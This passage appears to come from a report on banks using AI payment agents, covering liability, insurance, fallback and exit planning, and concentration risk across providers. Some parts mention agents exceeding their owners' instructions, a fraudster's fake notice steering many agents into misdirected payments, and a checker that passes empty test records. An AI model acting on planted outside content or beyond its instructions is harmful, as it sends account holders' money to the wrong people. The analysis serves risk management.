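Deciding who is responsible for an incident involves three separate questions. The supervisor wants to know whether the bank managed the service properly, the account holder wants to know whether the bank will return the money, and the bank and the provider have to settle who bears the cost. A bank that managed the service badly and has to repay the account holder can still recover the cost from the provider.

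The bank answers to the supervisor whatever the cause of the incident, but the cause affects how much criticism the bank deserves. If the bank tested the agent every night, stopped it within ten minutes of seeing the results and reported on time, the supervisor has little to criticise beyond the decision to let the agent release large payments. If an earlier test showed the same fault and nobody read the results, the supervisor should treat the incident much more seriously.

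Under EU payment law, a bank that pays the account number its customer gave it has carried out the payment correctly, even if the number was wrong. It then only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If the furniture maker's mistyped number had belonged to a stranger and the bank had paid it, the furniture maker would probably have borne the loss. But when the bank lets an agent replace the number, it pays an account the furniture maker never specified, and it would probably have to refund the €4,200 without undue delay.

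A bank that repairs payments instead of rejecting them takes on a risk that the law would otherwise leave largely with the account holder. It can reduce that risk by asking the account holder to confirm the corrected number, though this makes the repair less convenient.

### Five possible causes

How the cost is divided between the bank and the provider depends on the cause of the incident and the terms of the contract. The table gives the likely result if the contract has the clauses described earlier.

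| Cause | Best evidence | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The bank gave a bad instruction | Dated versions of the instruction | The bank |
| The bank gave the agent too much access | The credential's permissions | Mostly the bank |
| An intruder broke into the provider | The provider's security logs | The provider, up to its cap, if it broke its security promises |
| The provider changed the model without notice | Run records with exact model versions | The provider, up to its cap |
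| The agent made an error and nobody broke the contract | Both sets of records, which agree | The bank, unless the provider guaranteed the result |

Real incidents often have more than one cause. Suppose the bank's standing instruction told the agent to use "a number from an earlier payment to the same supplier". The old model always chose the latest number, but the new one doesn't. The bank will blame the model change, and the provider will blame the ambiguous instruction. They can test both explanations by running Tuesday's cases on both versions, first with the original instruction and then with one that asks for the latest number. If the clearer instruction prevents all 150 errors on the new version, the provider has a fair argument for sharing the cost.

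To hold the provider liable for breaking the notice clause, the bank also has to show that notice would have prevented the loss. The overnight test is good evidence of this, because the bank could have run it before the change and seen the 22 different answers. A bank that never retested after previous notices would have a weaker claim.

When an agent has excessive access, responsibility depends on how much that access added to the loss. If the agent's credential also let it change payees' names, but Tuesday's errors involved only account numbers, the extra permission broke the bank's policy but didn't cause the loss. If the bank had switched off the daily limit and the agent sent €15 million to the wrong accounts, the bank would be responsible for much of the loss.

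An intrusion at the provider can also become partly the bank's fault. If the provider warns the bank at noon and nobody cancels the credentials until six, the provider will argue that the bank should bear the afternoon's losses.

The last cause may be the most common, since even a well-tested agent makes some mistakes. A provider that promises only "reasonable skill and care" hasn't promised a correct result. A service target may not help either. If the provider promised that 99% of payments would go to the right account each month, 150 errors in 42,000 payments would still meet the target, with 99.6% correct. The bank can recover money from a provider that otherwise kept to the contract only if the contract sets a daily target or a fixed sum for each payment sent to the wrong account.

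### Who pays the €1.2 million

Suppose the bank has refunded the account holders and no recipient returns the money. The provider accepts that it broke the notice clause, but the contract caps its liability at one year's fees, or €300,000.

€1,200,000 − €300,000 = €900,000

The bank bears at least €900,000, and more if earlier claims in the same year have used up part of the cap. It also has to pay for staff time, complaints and lawyers. If the recipients returned 60% of the money, the remaining loss would be €480,000 and the bank would bear at least €180,000. Prompt requests to the receiving banks could therefore save the bank more than its claim against the provider.

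Contracts commonly cap liability at a year's fees. The standard business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 limited it to the fees of the previous 12 months. A bank that buys from a separate agent provider isn't a party to such terms, but they limit what the provider can recover from the model developer, so the provider has reason to pass that limit on to the bank. The provider can also reasonably argue that at €300,000 a year for 500,000 repairs, it earns €0.60 per repair and can't cover an €8,000 loss on many of them.

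Banks can negotiate a higher liability cap for particular events, such as an unannounced change or a security breach. A cap of five years' fees, or €1.5 million, would cover the whole loss if the provider had the money, but a start-up may be able to pay only what its insurance covers.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified events. The indemnities in the same 2025 terms mainly covered claims that the AI service infringed somebody's intellectual property, so a bank would need a clause that covered its refunds to account holders.

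Insurance can have a similar gap. A crime policy may pay only if there was a theft, and a cyber policy only if there was an intrusion. This incident involved neither. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began selling cover for AI errors through insurers at Lloyd's of London. A bank should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers an authorised agent paying the wrong account, even when there is no intruder or outage.

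In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose building compensation into the transaction. Their Agentic Risk Standard starts with a signed agreement that sets out the task, how to judge success, and the deadlines for delivery and claims. For a task such as writing a report, where the user risks only the fee, a third party holds the fee until someone has checked the work. For a task in which the agent controls money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter also prices the risk, charges a premium, and reimburses the user if a specified failure occurs. The underwriter may require the agent provider to put up collateral.

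The payment agent belongs in the second group. Under such an arrangement, the agreement might define a payment to the wrong account as a failure, so that the bank could claim without proving that the provider broke its contract. This would cover the fifth cause in the table, which ordinary liability clauses cover least well.

| Arrangement | What the bank might recover of €1.2 million | What could prevent it |
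|---|---|---|
| Cap at one year's fees | €300,000 | The provider kept to the contract |
| Cap at five years' fees for named events | €1.2 million | The provider can't pay |
| Typical indemnity | Nothing | It covers other kinds of claim |
| Insurance with a €100,000 excess | €1.1 million | The policy requires a theft or an intrusion |
| Agentic Risk Standard | Up to the agreed cover | No underwriter offers an acceptable price |

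The price is the main uncertainty. If a loss like this happened once every ten years, the expected cost would be €120,000 a year. With a quarter added for the underwriter's costs and profit, the premium would be €150,000, or half the provider's yearly fee. Nobody knows whether once in ten years is right, and every bank using the same provider could file a claim on the same morning. Hua and colleagues deliberately leave pricing to models for each type of task, and they tested the standard only in a simulation. Some of them work for companies that build payment systems for agents. The proposal usefully separates compensation from fault, but a bank can't rely on it yet.

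### When the account holder hires the agent

If the furniture maker's own agent picks the wrong account number, the bank may not have to bear the loss, because it didn't choose the agent and has no contract with the agent provider. In 2026 several large US banks wrote terms so that they wouldn't bear such losses.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) states that, from 24 November, the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as coming directly from the account holder. The bank may also block particular tools. According to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired, account holders are liable even when the AI misreads an instruction or exceeds its limits, unless consumer protection law provides an exception. The bank also says it has no duty to check whether the AI's instructions are valid.

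Other banks took different approaches. The Korea Daily reports that Citibank treats an AI's transactions as approved by the account holder, while JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents that log in with account holders' credentials. PNC restricted unauthorised transfers and payments by AI, and Bank of America warned people not to give AI systems their login details. The banks were reacting to an existing problem. In October, *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reported that banks were already seeing agents do things nobody had authorised.

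US law limits such terms. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers against unauthorised and incorrect electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove those rights by contract. But Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm, asks whether a purchase is unauthorised if the consumer gave an agent a card number and the agent then ordered 260 chicken nuggets. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that the usual limit on a consumer's liability may not apply when the consumer has handed over a card or login. Under the existing rules, a cardholder who lends a card to a relative is generally liable for what the relative spends, even beyond the agreed amount, until the cardholder tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission. Courts may have to decide whether the same rule applies when a consumer gives card details to an AI agent.

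The protection also depends on how the agent pays and who owns the account. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. The Act wouldn't protect the furniture maker if its account were a business account.

Banks have a strong practical argument against having to refund agents' mistakes. They may see what an agent spent but not what its owner asked for, so they can't tell a mistake from a purchase the owner regrets. If banks had to refund both, some people would claim that the agent had misunderstood them. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, argues that AI developers should be responsible for transaction accidents because the losses involve real money. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel likewise said that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds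 its instructions.

Consumer advocates can reply that an account holder is even less able than the bank to examine an agent, negotiate its terms or recover money from its provider. The bank can also reduce the risk at low cost, for example by asking the account holder to confirm the first payment to a new recipient, but it has less reason to do so if it bears no losses. It would probably be best for the agent provider to pay when its records show that the agent ignored an instruction, but the account holder would first need a way to obtain those records.

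In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was investigating whether major banks' terms shifted these losses unfairly. A new California agency that includes the state's financial regulator had already announced a wider investigation of how businesses use AI (Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI* (2026)). In November, the agency was considering court action against companies that break state rules, and its head, Rohit Chopra, who formerly ran the federal consumer finance regulator, said that licensing rules still apply when companies use AI (EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026)). The banks named here hold national charters, which may limit what a state can do. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI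 Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the use of agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

In the UK, banks' terms generally forbid account holders to share login details with anyone except licensed open banking firms, so a customer who gives an agent their password would usually break them. The FCA addresses its November expectations for agents to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, which suggests it doesn't see agents as a matter for banks alone.

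UK and EU law already has a procedure for sharing losses when a licensed company starts a payment from somebody's bank account. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank normally refunds the account holder by the end of the next business day. The licensed company must then compensate the bank if it was at fault, and it must carry insurance or a similar guarantee for such claims. Applying this procedure to agents would spare account holders from pursuing an AI company themselves. It would work only for agents whose providers are licensed, and it wouldn't settle cases in which the account holder approved the payment without noticing that the agent had chosen the wrong supplier.

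## Limiting one firm's dependence on a provider: fallback and exit

Compensation from the agent provider can cover a past loss, but the bank still has to repair the next day's payments. If the provider fails, or the bank has to leave it, the bank needs another way to handle 2,000 cases a day. How well it copes depends partly on what else stops working at the same time.

### Dependence that a supplier list hides

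Suppose the illustrative bank now uses five agents from five providers, and each agent does a fifth of the work. The work looks well spread on a list of suppliers.

A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the percentage shares. It reaches 10,000 when one supplier does everything. Five shares of 20% give:

5 × 20² = 2,000

But if four of the five providers use the same model developer, that developer has a share of 80% and the other developer has 20%:

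80² + 20² = 6,800

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally used suppliers that would produce the same index value. The bank has five agent providers, but only the equivalent of about one and a half model developers.

The Basel Committee counts this case as concentration risk within one bank, along with reliance on several providers in the same region. The bank's register may not show this concentration, because if only the payment agent is critical, the register can leave out the developers behind the other four agents.

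The bank therefore has to ask every agent provider which companies it relies on. That can be a long list. According to the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025), banks' outsourcing contracts have four subcontractors on average. The answers for the five agents might look like this:

| Agent | Agent provider | Model developer | Backup model | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment repair | A | Developer 1 | None | Cloud 1 |
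| Missing documents | B | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Cloud 1 |
| Account reconciliation | C | Developer 1 | None | Cloud 2 |
| Complaint sorting | D | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Cloud 2 |
| Draft letters | E | Developer 2 | Developer 1 | Cloud 1 |

The bank can use this map to work out which agents stop when a company fails. If Developer 1 goes offline, the agents for payment repair and reconciliation stop, while two others switch to Developer 2, provided the backups work. If Cloud 1 goes offline, the agents for payment repair, missing documents and draft letters stop.

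The bank can check the answers against the model names in its run records, since a salesperson may describe the standard setup without knowing about a backup. It should also check which providers its emergency tools depend on. If the payments team plans to repair cases by hand with a search assistant that runs on Developer 1's model, it could lose the assistant and the agent at the same time. *Digital dependence of the financial sector*, a report by the Dutch markets regulator (AFM) and central bank (DNB), warns that fallbacks may prove inadequate when several parties share the same dependencies.

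### What the index misses

The index of 6,800 gives a drafted letter and a released payment equal weight. If providers A and E swapped developers, the index would stay the same, but payment repair would no longer depend on the developer behind most of the bank's other agents. If the bank instead measured shares by the money each agent can release, the payment agent would have 100% and the index would be 10,000, whatever the other four agents did.

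It also does not show how long a replacement would take. A bank that could move its letter drafting to another model in an afternoon faces little risk from relying on one developer for that work.

Services that the bank classifies as minor can matter more in combination. The Basel Committee wants banks to apply stricter oversight to non-critical arrangements if their simultaneous failure could seriously harm critical operations. Suppose the bank plans to cover for the reconciliation agent by borrowing six people from payments, and for the payment agent by borrowing six people from reconciliation. Either plan works if only one agent fails, but if Developer 1 fails, both agents stop and neither team has people to spare.

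A lower index is not always safer. With five providers, the bank has five sets of credentials that someone could steal and five streams of updates to test. Financial firms told AFM and DNB about using several vendors to gain flexibility, but the two authorities found this approach costly and technically complex.

The index is most useful for noticing change. If it rises from 5,200 to 6,800, one provider may have moved to a developer the bank already relied on heavily. OSFI suggests reporting material concentration to senior managers and the board. They would learn more from a list of the services that would stop together than from the index.

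### When the agent stops without warning

Suppose the payment agent's provider goes offline at 09:00 on a Monday and can't say when it will return. Since the bank first planned for this, a better repair screen has cut a manual repair from ten minutes to six, but two of the bank's ten trained employees have left.

At six minutes each, 2,000 cases take 200 hours, a day's work for about 27 people. The eight remaining employees can clear 600 a day, so the backlog grows by 1,400 a day. By Friday evening, 7,000 payments worth about €21 million are waiting.

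The backlog would also outlast the outage. The agent's €7 million daily limit allows only about 330 payments beyond a normal day's work. If the eight employees also kept repairing 600 a day, clearing the backlog would take about a week and a half. The bank should decide in advance whether to raise the limit during that time and who could approve the increase.

The table compares the main fallbacks. The costs are invented, except that staff time follows from the €36 an hour used earlier.

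| Fallback | Yearly cost of keeping it ready | How soon it can start | Cases a day | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight trained employees | Little, if they have other work | Within an hour | 600 | They leave or get out of practice |
| Nineteen more as a reserve | €21,000, for four practice days each | The next morning | About 1,400 more | Their own departments need them |
| Second agent provider | €100,000 | The same day, if it already handles live cases | 2,000 | It relies on the same developer or cloud company |
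| Self-hosted model | €400,000 | The same day, if engineers maintain it | 1,500, with the rest going to staff | The engineers leave |
| Pause | Almost nothing | Within minutes | None | Account holders miss urgent deadlines |

Keeping 27 people on payment repair permanently would cost about €1.8 million a year, six times the agent provider's fee. Training staff from other departments as a reserve would be much cheaper, though their normal work would stop while they help.

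A second provider can handle the full volume, but a contract alone doesn't make it ready. The bank could send it 200 cases every business day to keep its access, instructions and staff contacts current. At that rate, it would take two and a half years to handle the 126,000 clean cases that would support "at most one harmful error a month". In an emergency, the bank should therefore start it with a lower release limit and send the larger payments to staff.

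A self-hosted model, which the bank runs on its own computers, can keep working even if both the agent provider and the model developer disappear. But the bank has to build the software around the model itself. It also has to test the result as a new agent, because Han found that changing this software can change a model's decisions. AFM and DNB note that firms can sometimes run advanced cloud services on their own infrastructure, but typically at higher cost or with fewer functions.

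During a pause, the bank returns failed payments to the account holders and asks them to correct the details. This takes little preparation but annoys them. If one in ten account holders phoned for six minutes, answering the calls would take 20 hours of staff time a day, or nearly three people's work.

The best plan for this bank on the first day is probably to combine the cheapest options. The eight employees repair the 600 most urgent payments, such as wages and rent, and the bank returns the other 1,400 at once so that no backlog builds up. The reserve can take over more of the work from the next morning. A second provider is worth its cost if the bank expects outages lasting weeks. A small bank with 100 failed payments a day needs only ten hours of manual work a day, so two trained people may be all the fallback it needs.

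The Basel Committee also mentions using one provider that operates in several regions. That helps if a data centre floods, but not if the provider goes bankrupt or sends a faulty update to every region.

### Keeping staff able to do the work

Manual repair is a reliable fallback only while people remember how to do it. If the agent passes 2% of its cases to staff, the eight employees share 40 a day, or five each. Those cases are unusual, so handling them is poor practice for repairing 75 ordinary ones before the end of the day.

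Staff turnover makes this worse. If a quarter of the team leaves each year, after three years only three or four of the original eight remain, and their replacements may never have worked without the agent. If the average repair rose back to ten minutes, the team of eight could clear only 360 cases a day, but the plan would still list 600 unless somebody had measured the team's speed.

The practice days can prevent much of this, and the bank can also use them to check the agent. On each practice day, the 19 reserve employees repair about 1,400 live cases without seeing the agent's answers, and the bank compares the two sets of answers before releasing the payments. The bank learns how fast its staff work and how often they disagree with the agent.

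The Basel Committee expects banks to keep enough knowledge in-house to assess and manage the risks from their providers. An employee who has never traced a supplier's correct account number will struggle to judge whether the agent did so properly.

### Half-finished payments

When the provider goes offline at 09:00, the agent is partway through some cases. If it has just sent the bank's payment system an instruction to release the furniture maker's €4,200 and no reply arrives, the provider's software can't determine whether a second attempt would pay the supplier twice.

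In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi tested how software should respond to 12 kinds of scripted situation, including refusals, timeouts and lost replies. They ran 50 variations of each one under four different retry policies, which made 2,400 episodes. A separate ledger recorded what each supplier had actually done, so duplicate actions would be visible even when success was reported.

| Policy | What it does after an error | Main result |
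|---|---|---|
| Their own software | Tries another supplier after a definite refusal, but stops if the outcome is unknown | Completed all 50 refused requests; never repeated an action at a second supplier |
| A version built from standard parts | The same | The same in every episode |
| Retry everything | Tries the next supplier | Repeated the action in all 50 lost-reply cases |
| Stop at everything | Gives up | Completed none of the 50 refused requests |

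Retrying everything also duplicated the action every time a supplier acted but returned a garbled reply or one without the required evidence. It did better than the cautious policies in one situation, when the request timed out before the supplier had acted. Retrying then completed all 50 requests safely, while the cautious policies completed none.

Since the software can't distinguish those timeouts from lost replies, the bank has to risk either a late payment or a duplicate one. A late payment is usually better, because an employee can look it up and release it within minutes, while recovering a duplicate requires asking someone else to return the money.

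The experiment used simulated suppliers and no AI model, so it can't show whether a real agent would wait after learning that an outcome was unknown, or would request the same payment again under a new number. The 50 variations changed the details of the request, so they weren't 50 different faults. Waghmare and Sufi developed the software they tested, but the version built from standard parts did equally well, so a bank doesn't need their product to get the benefit.

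Unlike the software in the experiment, the bank can look up each open case in its own payment system. If about 40 cases are open when the provider fails, one employee can check them in 80 minutes.

The bank must then pass each case to the second provider under its original number, so that the payment system's limit of one release per case still applies.

The list of open cases must also survive the failure. In Waghmare and Sufi's restart tests, software that kept its list only in memory had no record of its requests after restarting. After every lost reply, it started again with the other supplier and repeated the action. Software that saved the list to disk went back to the original supplier. The bank's own logs can serve the same purpose if staff can read them without the provider.

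### How hard providers are to replace

Most banks expect trouble replacing the providers of their critical services. The ECB found that 82% of the critical functions that large euro area banks outsourced to external providers were difficult or impossible to move to another provider, up from 80% a year earlier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. This means that about 78% of all the critical functions outsourced to external providers were difficult or impossible to move either way.

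The data come from registers that the banks filled in themselves at the end of 2023, before DORA took effect, and cover all kinds of outsourcing. It's unclear exactly what the 82% measures, because the text describes a share of functions while the chart refers to a share of spending. The ECB analyses the registers every year, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a newer figure, and Waghmare and Sufi were still citing this one in November.

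In March 2026 the ECB (2026) reported that some banks were behind on DORA's requirements, particularly in continuity planning and renegotiating contracts with providers. It planned on-site inspections to check their progress.

A hosted agent may be easier to replace than a bank's core accounting system, which can hold decades of data in a format that only one company supports. The payment agent's instructions are in ordinary language, and the bank could give them to another provider the same day. The evidence that the agent works is much harder to transfer because it applies to one model inside one provider's software, and the bank has to collect most of it again for the replacement.

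### Leaving in order

The illustrative contract requires 90 days' notice, or about 13 weeks. If the bank has already chosen a replacement and signed a contract with it, a planned exit could follow this timetable:

| Weeks | Step | When the bank can move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Export the instructions, run records and test cases | Staff can open everything without the old provider's software |
| 3–5 | Retest on the replacement | The replacement meets the minimum results set in advance |
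| 6–12 | Run both agents | Staff have examined the cases where the answers differ |
| 13 | Revoke the old provider's credentials | A test call with each credential fails |
| After 13 | Confirm deletion | The bank has written confirmation covering every company that held copies |

The export should include every version of the instructions, the list of tools, and the approvals. It probably won't include the text the provider wrote around the bank's instructions, because that belongs to the provider. The replacement may therefore behave differently even with the same model, and instructions written for one model may need rewording for another.

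While both agents run, only one should have authority to release a given payment. If the bank gives the replacement a share of the releases, both agents' payments need to count towards the same daily limit, because separate €7 million limits would let them release €14 million a day.

If both agents work on every case for seven weeks, the bank gets 70,000 comparisons. Even if it finds no harmful error, this supports only the claim that the replacement makes at most about two a month. If staff read only the cases where the agents differ, they will miss errors that both agents make. A lower release limit for the first few months would reduce the cost of those errors.

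The bank should first take back or finish every open case, then revoke every credential on its list, including refresh tokens and any access the provider has to test systems. The provider should delete its records last, because the bank can't ask for a missing run record once the provider has destroyed it. Account holders may dispute payments for 13 months, so the bank keeps its own copy of the records. The old provider has to get confirmation of deletion from the model developer and the cloud company. Copies in backups may last longer, in which case the bank should get their expiry date.

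A sudden exit reverses part of this order. If the provider goes bankrupt, the bank should revoke the credentials first, because the people who guarded them may have left. The bank may not be able to export anything by then, so it needs up-to-date copies before the failure. This is another reason for the provider to send run records to the bank as the agent works.

The Basel Committee warns that unplanned exits may be rarer than planned ones but riskier. For critical services, it expects banks to name an emergency group in advance and have a way to approve extra spending. It wants exit plans to rest on plausible scenarios, such as bankruptcy. The provider could also lose its access to the model, or a government could intervene. AFM and DNB describe a scenario in which a foreign state orders technology companies to stop or degrade their services to European clients. In that case, a second provider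 that depends on a company in the same country would be little help.

### What a credible exit test looks like

A bank can write a convincing exit plan that nobody could carry out. The Basel Committee expects banks to test whether the budget, people, technical infrastructure, knowledge and data needed for the plan would be available. Managers who talk through the plan in a meeting may discover that nobody knows who holds the list of credentials, but they can't find out that way how many payments the staff can repair.

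The illustrative bank could test its fallback by refusing the agent's calls from 09:00 to 13:00 on an ordinary Tuesday, without warning the payments team. About 1,000 cases would arrive in that time. If the eight employees repaired 300 as planned, 700 would wait. The agent could take about 330 of them the next day without exceeding its limit, and the staff could clear the rest. The backlog would therefore be manageable, and the test would show whether staff can find the open cases, avoid releasing any payment twice and work at the planned speed.

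To test the replacement, the bank could have its staff set up the second provider's agent in the test copy from the exported files, without help from the first provider. They would then run 3,000 past cases and compare the results with the minimums set in advance. If they have to ask the first provider what a field means, the export was incomplete.

A supervisor should ask how many cases the test used, because a record can show no failures simply because it contains no test cases. Waghmare and Sufi also examined a checker that decides whether a record of a supplier replacement is acceptable. It accepted four of the 160 possible records they gave it, including one with no test cases. It would also have accepted a record with one easy case.

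An exit can take much longer than a test of it. The technical switch might take two days, while checking a new provider and negotiating its contract might take four months. If the agent provider gave 90 days' notice, the bank would have no replacement when the service ended, unless it had started earlier or could use a contractual transition period. The test report should therefore give separate times for choosing a provider, signing the contract, setting up access and moving the work.

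The bank should compare the test results with what it has told its supervisor. Its register entry gives a recovery target of one business day, but the eight employees can clear only 30% of a day's cases. Even with all 19 reserves, the bank would need nearly everyone to turn up to meet the target. It can train more people, keep a second provider ready or change the target, but it shouldn't leave that target in the register after a test has shown that the bank can't meet it.

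## When many firms depend on one agent provider

A fallback can pass every test at one bank and still fail in an emergency because other banks need it at the same time. Suppose the illustrative bank's exit plan relies on a second agent provider that can take 10,000 extra cases a day, enough for five banks this size. If 60 banks this size lose the same agent and all planned to switch to the second provider, 55 of them have no replacement. None of them could have found this out by testing, because no bank sees another's exit plan.

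### One hundred banks

Suppose 100 banks each use a payment agent that fails on 1% of days, and no two agents have a supplier in common. On an average day one agent fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* agents fail on the same day is:

C(100, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* banks out of 100. Adding up the results for ten or more failures gives a probability of about 0.00000008, or one day in 13 million.

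Now suppose 60 of the banks move to a single provider, which also fails on 1% of days. The average number of failures stays the same:

60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.01 = 1

| | 100 separate providers | 60 banks share one provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents failing per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which no agent fails | 37% | 66% |
| Days on which ten or more fail | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |

With a shared provider, most days have fewer failures because the 60 banks no longer fail at separate times. But on two or three business days a year, all 60 fail together and have to repair 120,000 payments, worth about €360 million, by other means.

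Each bank's own agent still fails on 1% of days, so a bank has no reason to pay extra for a less popular provider. It may even have a good reason to choose a popular one, because a large provider can afford more engineers. If the shared provider failed on only 0.5% of days, every bank using it would be better off and the average would fall to 0.7 failures a day, but all 60 would still fail together about once a year. Economists call a cost that one firm's choice imposes on others an externality. ESRB (2025), a report for the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, treats externalities as one reason for regulating AI in finance.

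Sixty banks repairing payments by hand would not cause a financial crisis, because very few payments need repair. A delay at 60 banks would matter much more if their agents moved cash between banks, because it could leave other banks unable to pay.

### Four routes to common harm

An outage is only one way for a shared provider to harm many banks at once.

| Route | What each bank notices | What limits the damage |
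|---|---|---|
| Outage | The agent stops, usually within minutes of the fault | Manual repair, or a fallback with different suppliers |
| Faulty update | The agent works normally but makes more errors | Releasing updates to a few banks first |
| Theft of many clients' credentials | Possibly nothing for days | Limits and approvals in each bank's own systems |
| Similar wrong decisions | A few errors that look like bad luck | Checks that don't use AI, and comparing errors across banks |

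The first three routes exist only when banks depend on the same company. Similar wrong decisions can occur even when every bank has a different agent provider and model developer.

### An outage: AWS in October 2025

On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon Web Services' data centres in northern Virginia disrupted companies around the world. One copy of a program that maintains the internet address of an AWS database fell behind another copy and replaced the current address list with an old one. A clean-up step then deleted the old list, and other systems could no longer find the database.

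AWS restored the address in just under three hours. But many of its other services relied on that database and had fallen behind, so full recovery took about 15 hours. Downdetector, a website where people report outages, received more than 17 million reports. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using their banks' services, although the fault was across the Atlantic.

A hosted agent is exposed to this kind of failure through companies its bank has no contract with. The payment agent works only when its provider, the model developer and the cloud company are all working. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the agent is available about 99.7% of the time. If a hundred agent providers rent from the same cloud company, an outage there can also stop them all at once.

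Recovery is also slow when banks share a provider. When the provider comes back after a day's outage, 60 banks together have 120,000 old cases waiting and 120,000 new ones arriving that day. If the provider can handle only 10% more than its normal load, it needs ten days to clear the backlog, however carefully each bank has planned its own recovery.

### A faulty update: CrowdStrike in July 2024

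On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running its software. The file made the software look for a 21st value in a list of 20, and the computers crashed. An automated check should have caught the mistake but was also faulty. CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its clients at once instead of starting with a small group.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, had crashed by then. Staff had to repair many of them one at a time. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, including about $1.15 billion at banks.

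A hosted agent would be easier to restore, because the provider can switch back to the old version on its own computers and nobody has to visit a crashed machine. But a crash also gives people some protection, because a crashed computer can't send money, whereas an agent with a faulty update keeps working.

The update that made the illustrative agent send 150 payments to the wrong accounts in one day would have misdirected 9,000 payments, worth €72 million, if 60 similar banks had received it on the same morning. If the provider had updated six banks first and waited a day, the damage would have been 900 payments worth €7.2 million, provided that one of the six noticed in time. Those six banks take more risk than the others, so the provider should rotate which banks go first.

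The banks' contracts may also fail to protect them if all 60 claim at once. A liability cap of €300,000 per bank allows claims of up to €18 million in total, which is everything the provider earns from these banks in a year. Claims of that size could bankrupt the provider, and the banks would then permanently lose the service because of a one-day error.

### Theft of many clients' credentials

An intruder who obtains one provider's store of tokens can reach many firms. The thefts through Salesloft's Drift chat agent potentially affected more than 700 organisations. For payment agents, the worst case depends on the limits the banks set. With an hourly limit of €1.5 million at each of 60 banks, a thief could try to send €90 million in the first hour. If every bank also required an employee to approve payments to unfamiliar accounts, most of those attempts would fail.

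According to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026), about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a third party, and malicious acts made up a fairly small share of the major ones. Accidents therefore seem to be the more common problem. But these figures count incidents at each bank separately, and a single theft from a provider could affect dozens of banks.

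### When different models make the same mistake

Experiments suggest that even if 60 banks used 60 different models, their mistakes would be related. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions with four possible answers, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

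Models from the same developer were more alike, as expected. More worryingly, the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion, using a measure that adjusts for accurate models agreeing more often anyway. One plausible explanation is that developers train on much the same text.

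The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't give the chance that two banks' agents will fail on the same payment. That chance also depends on how often one agent gets a case wrong when the other does. Suppose each agent is wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one case in 10,000. If each agent also got wrong half the cases that the other did, both would be wrong in one case in 200, or 50 times as often.

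The experiments used exam-style questions and models that newer ones have since replaced. Nobody has measured the overlap for payment repair. It could well be lower, because each agent works from its own bank's records, and a wrong account number in one bank's files won't be in another's. It could be higher where agents read the same outside material. For example, a fraudster might publish a convincing notice that a timber supplier has changed banks. If 60 agents acted on it and each sent one payment of €8,000, the fraudster would collect €480,000, while each sending bank would see a single error. The bank that received all 60 payments would be best placed to spot the fraud.

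Researchers have mostly used simulations to study agents that make financial decisions, and the results depend on the type of AI. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that learn by trial and error with large language models. The trial-and-error programs coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run, in which each withdraws its money because others might. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. 凤凰网财经 describes a Wharton simulation in which trading programs that never communicated gradually came to manipulate prices. A supervisor therefore can't assume that agents will all act alike, or that agents that don't communicate will act independently.

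Banks can also lose evidence together. On the day a developer withdraws a model, every bank that used it loses the chance to rerun its disputed cases. Han proposes that firms with the same provider share this risk, but this is untested.

### What supervisors know about market shares

To judge these risks, a supervisor needs to know how many banks rely on each company and for what. The available surveys give only a rough picture.

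In the UK's 2024 survey, the three largest suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. In the 2026 survey, three suppliers held 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships, 凤凰网财经 reports. The later figure includes computing power, so the two cloud figures may not be fully comparable, and the rise of six percentage points is weak evidence that concentration has increased.

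A global survey shows more clearly which model developers firms use. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. The shares add up to more than 100% because many firms use several developers. The three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of firms.

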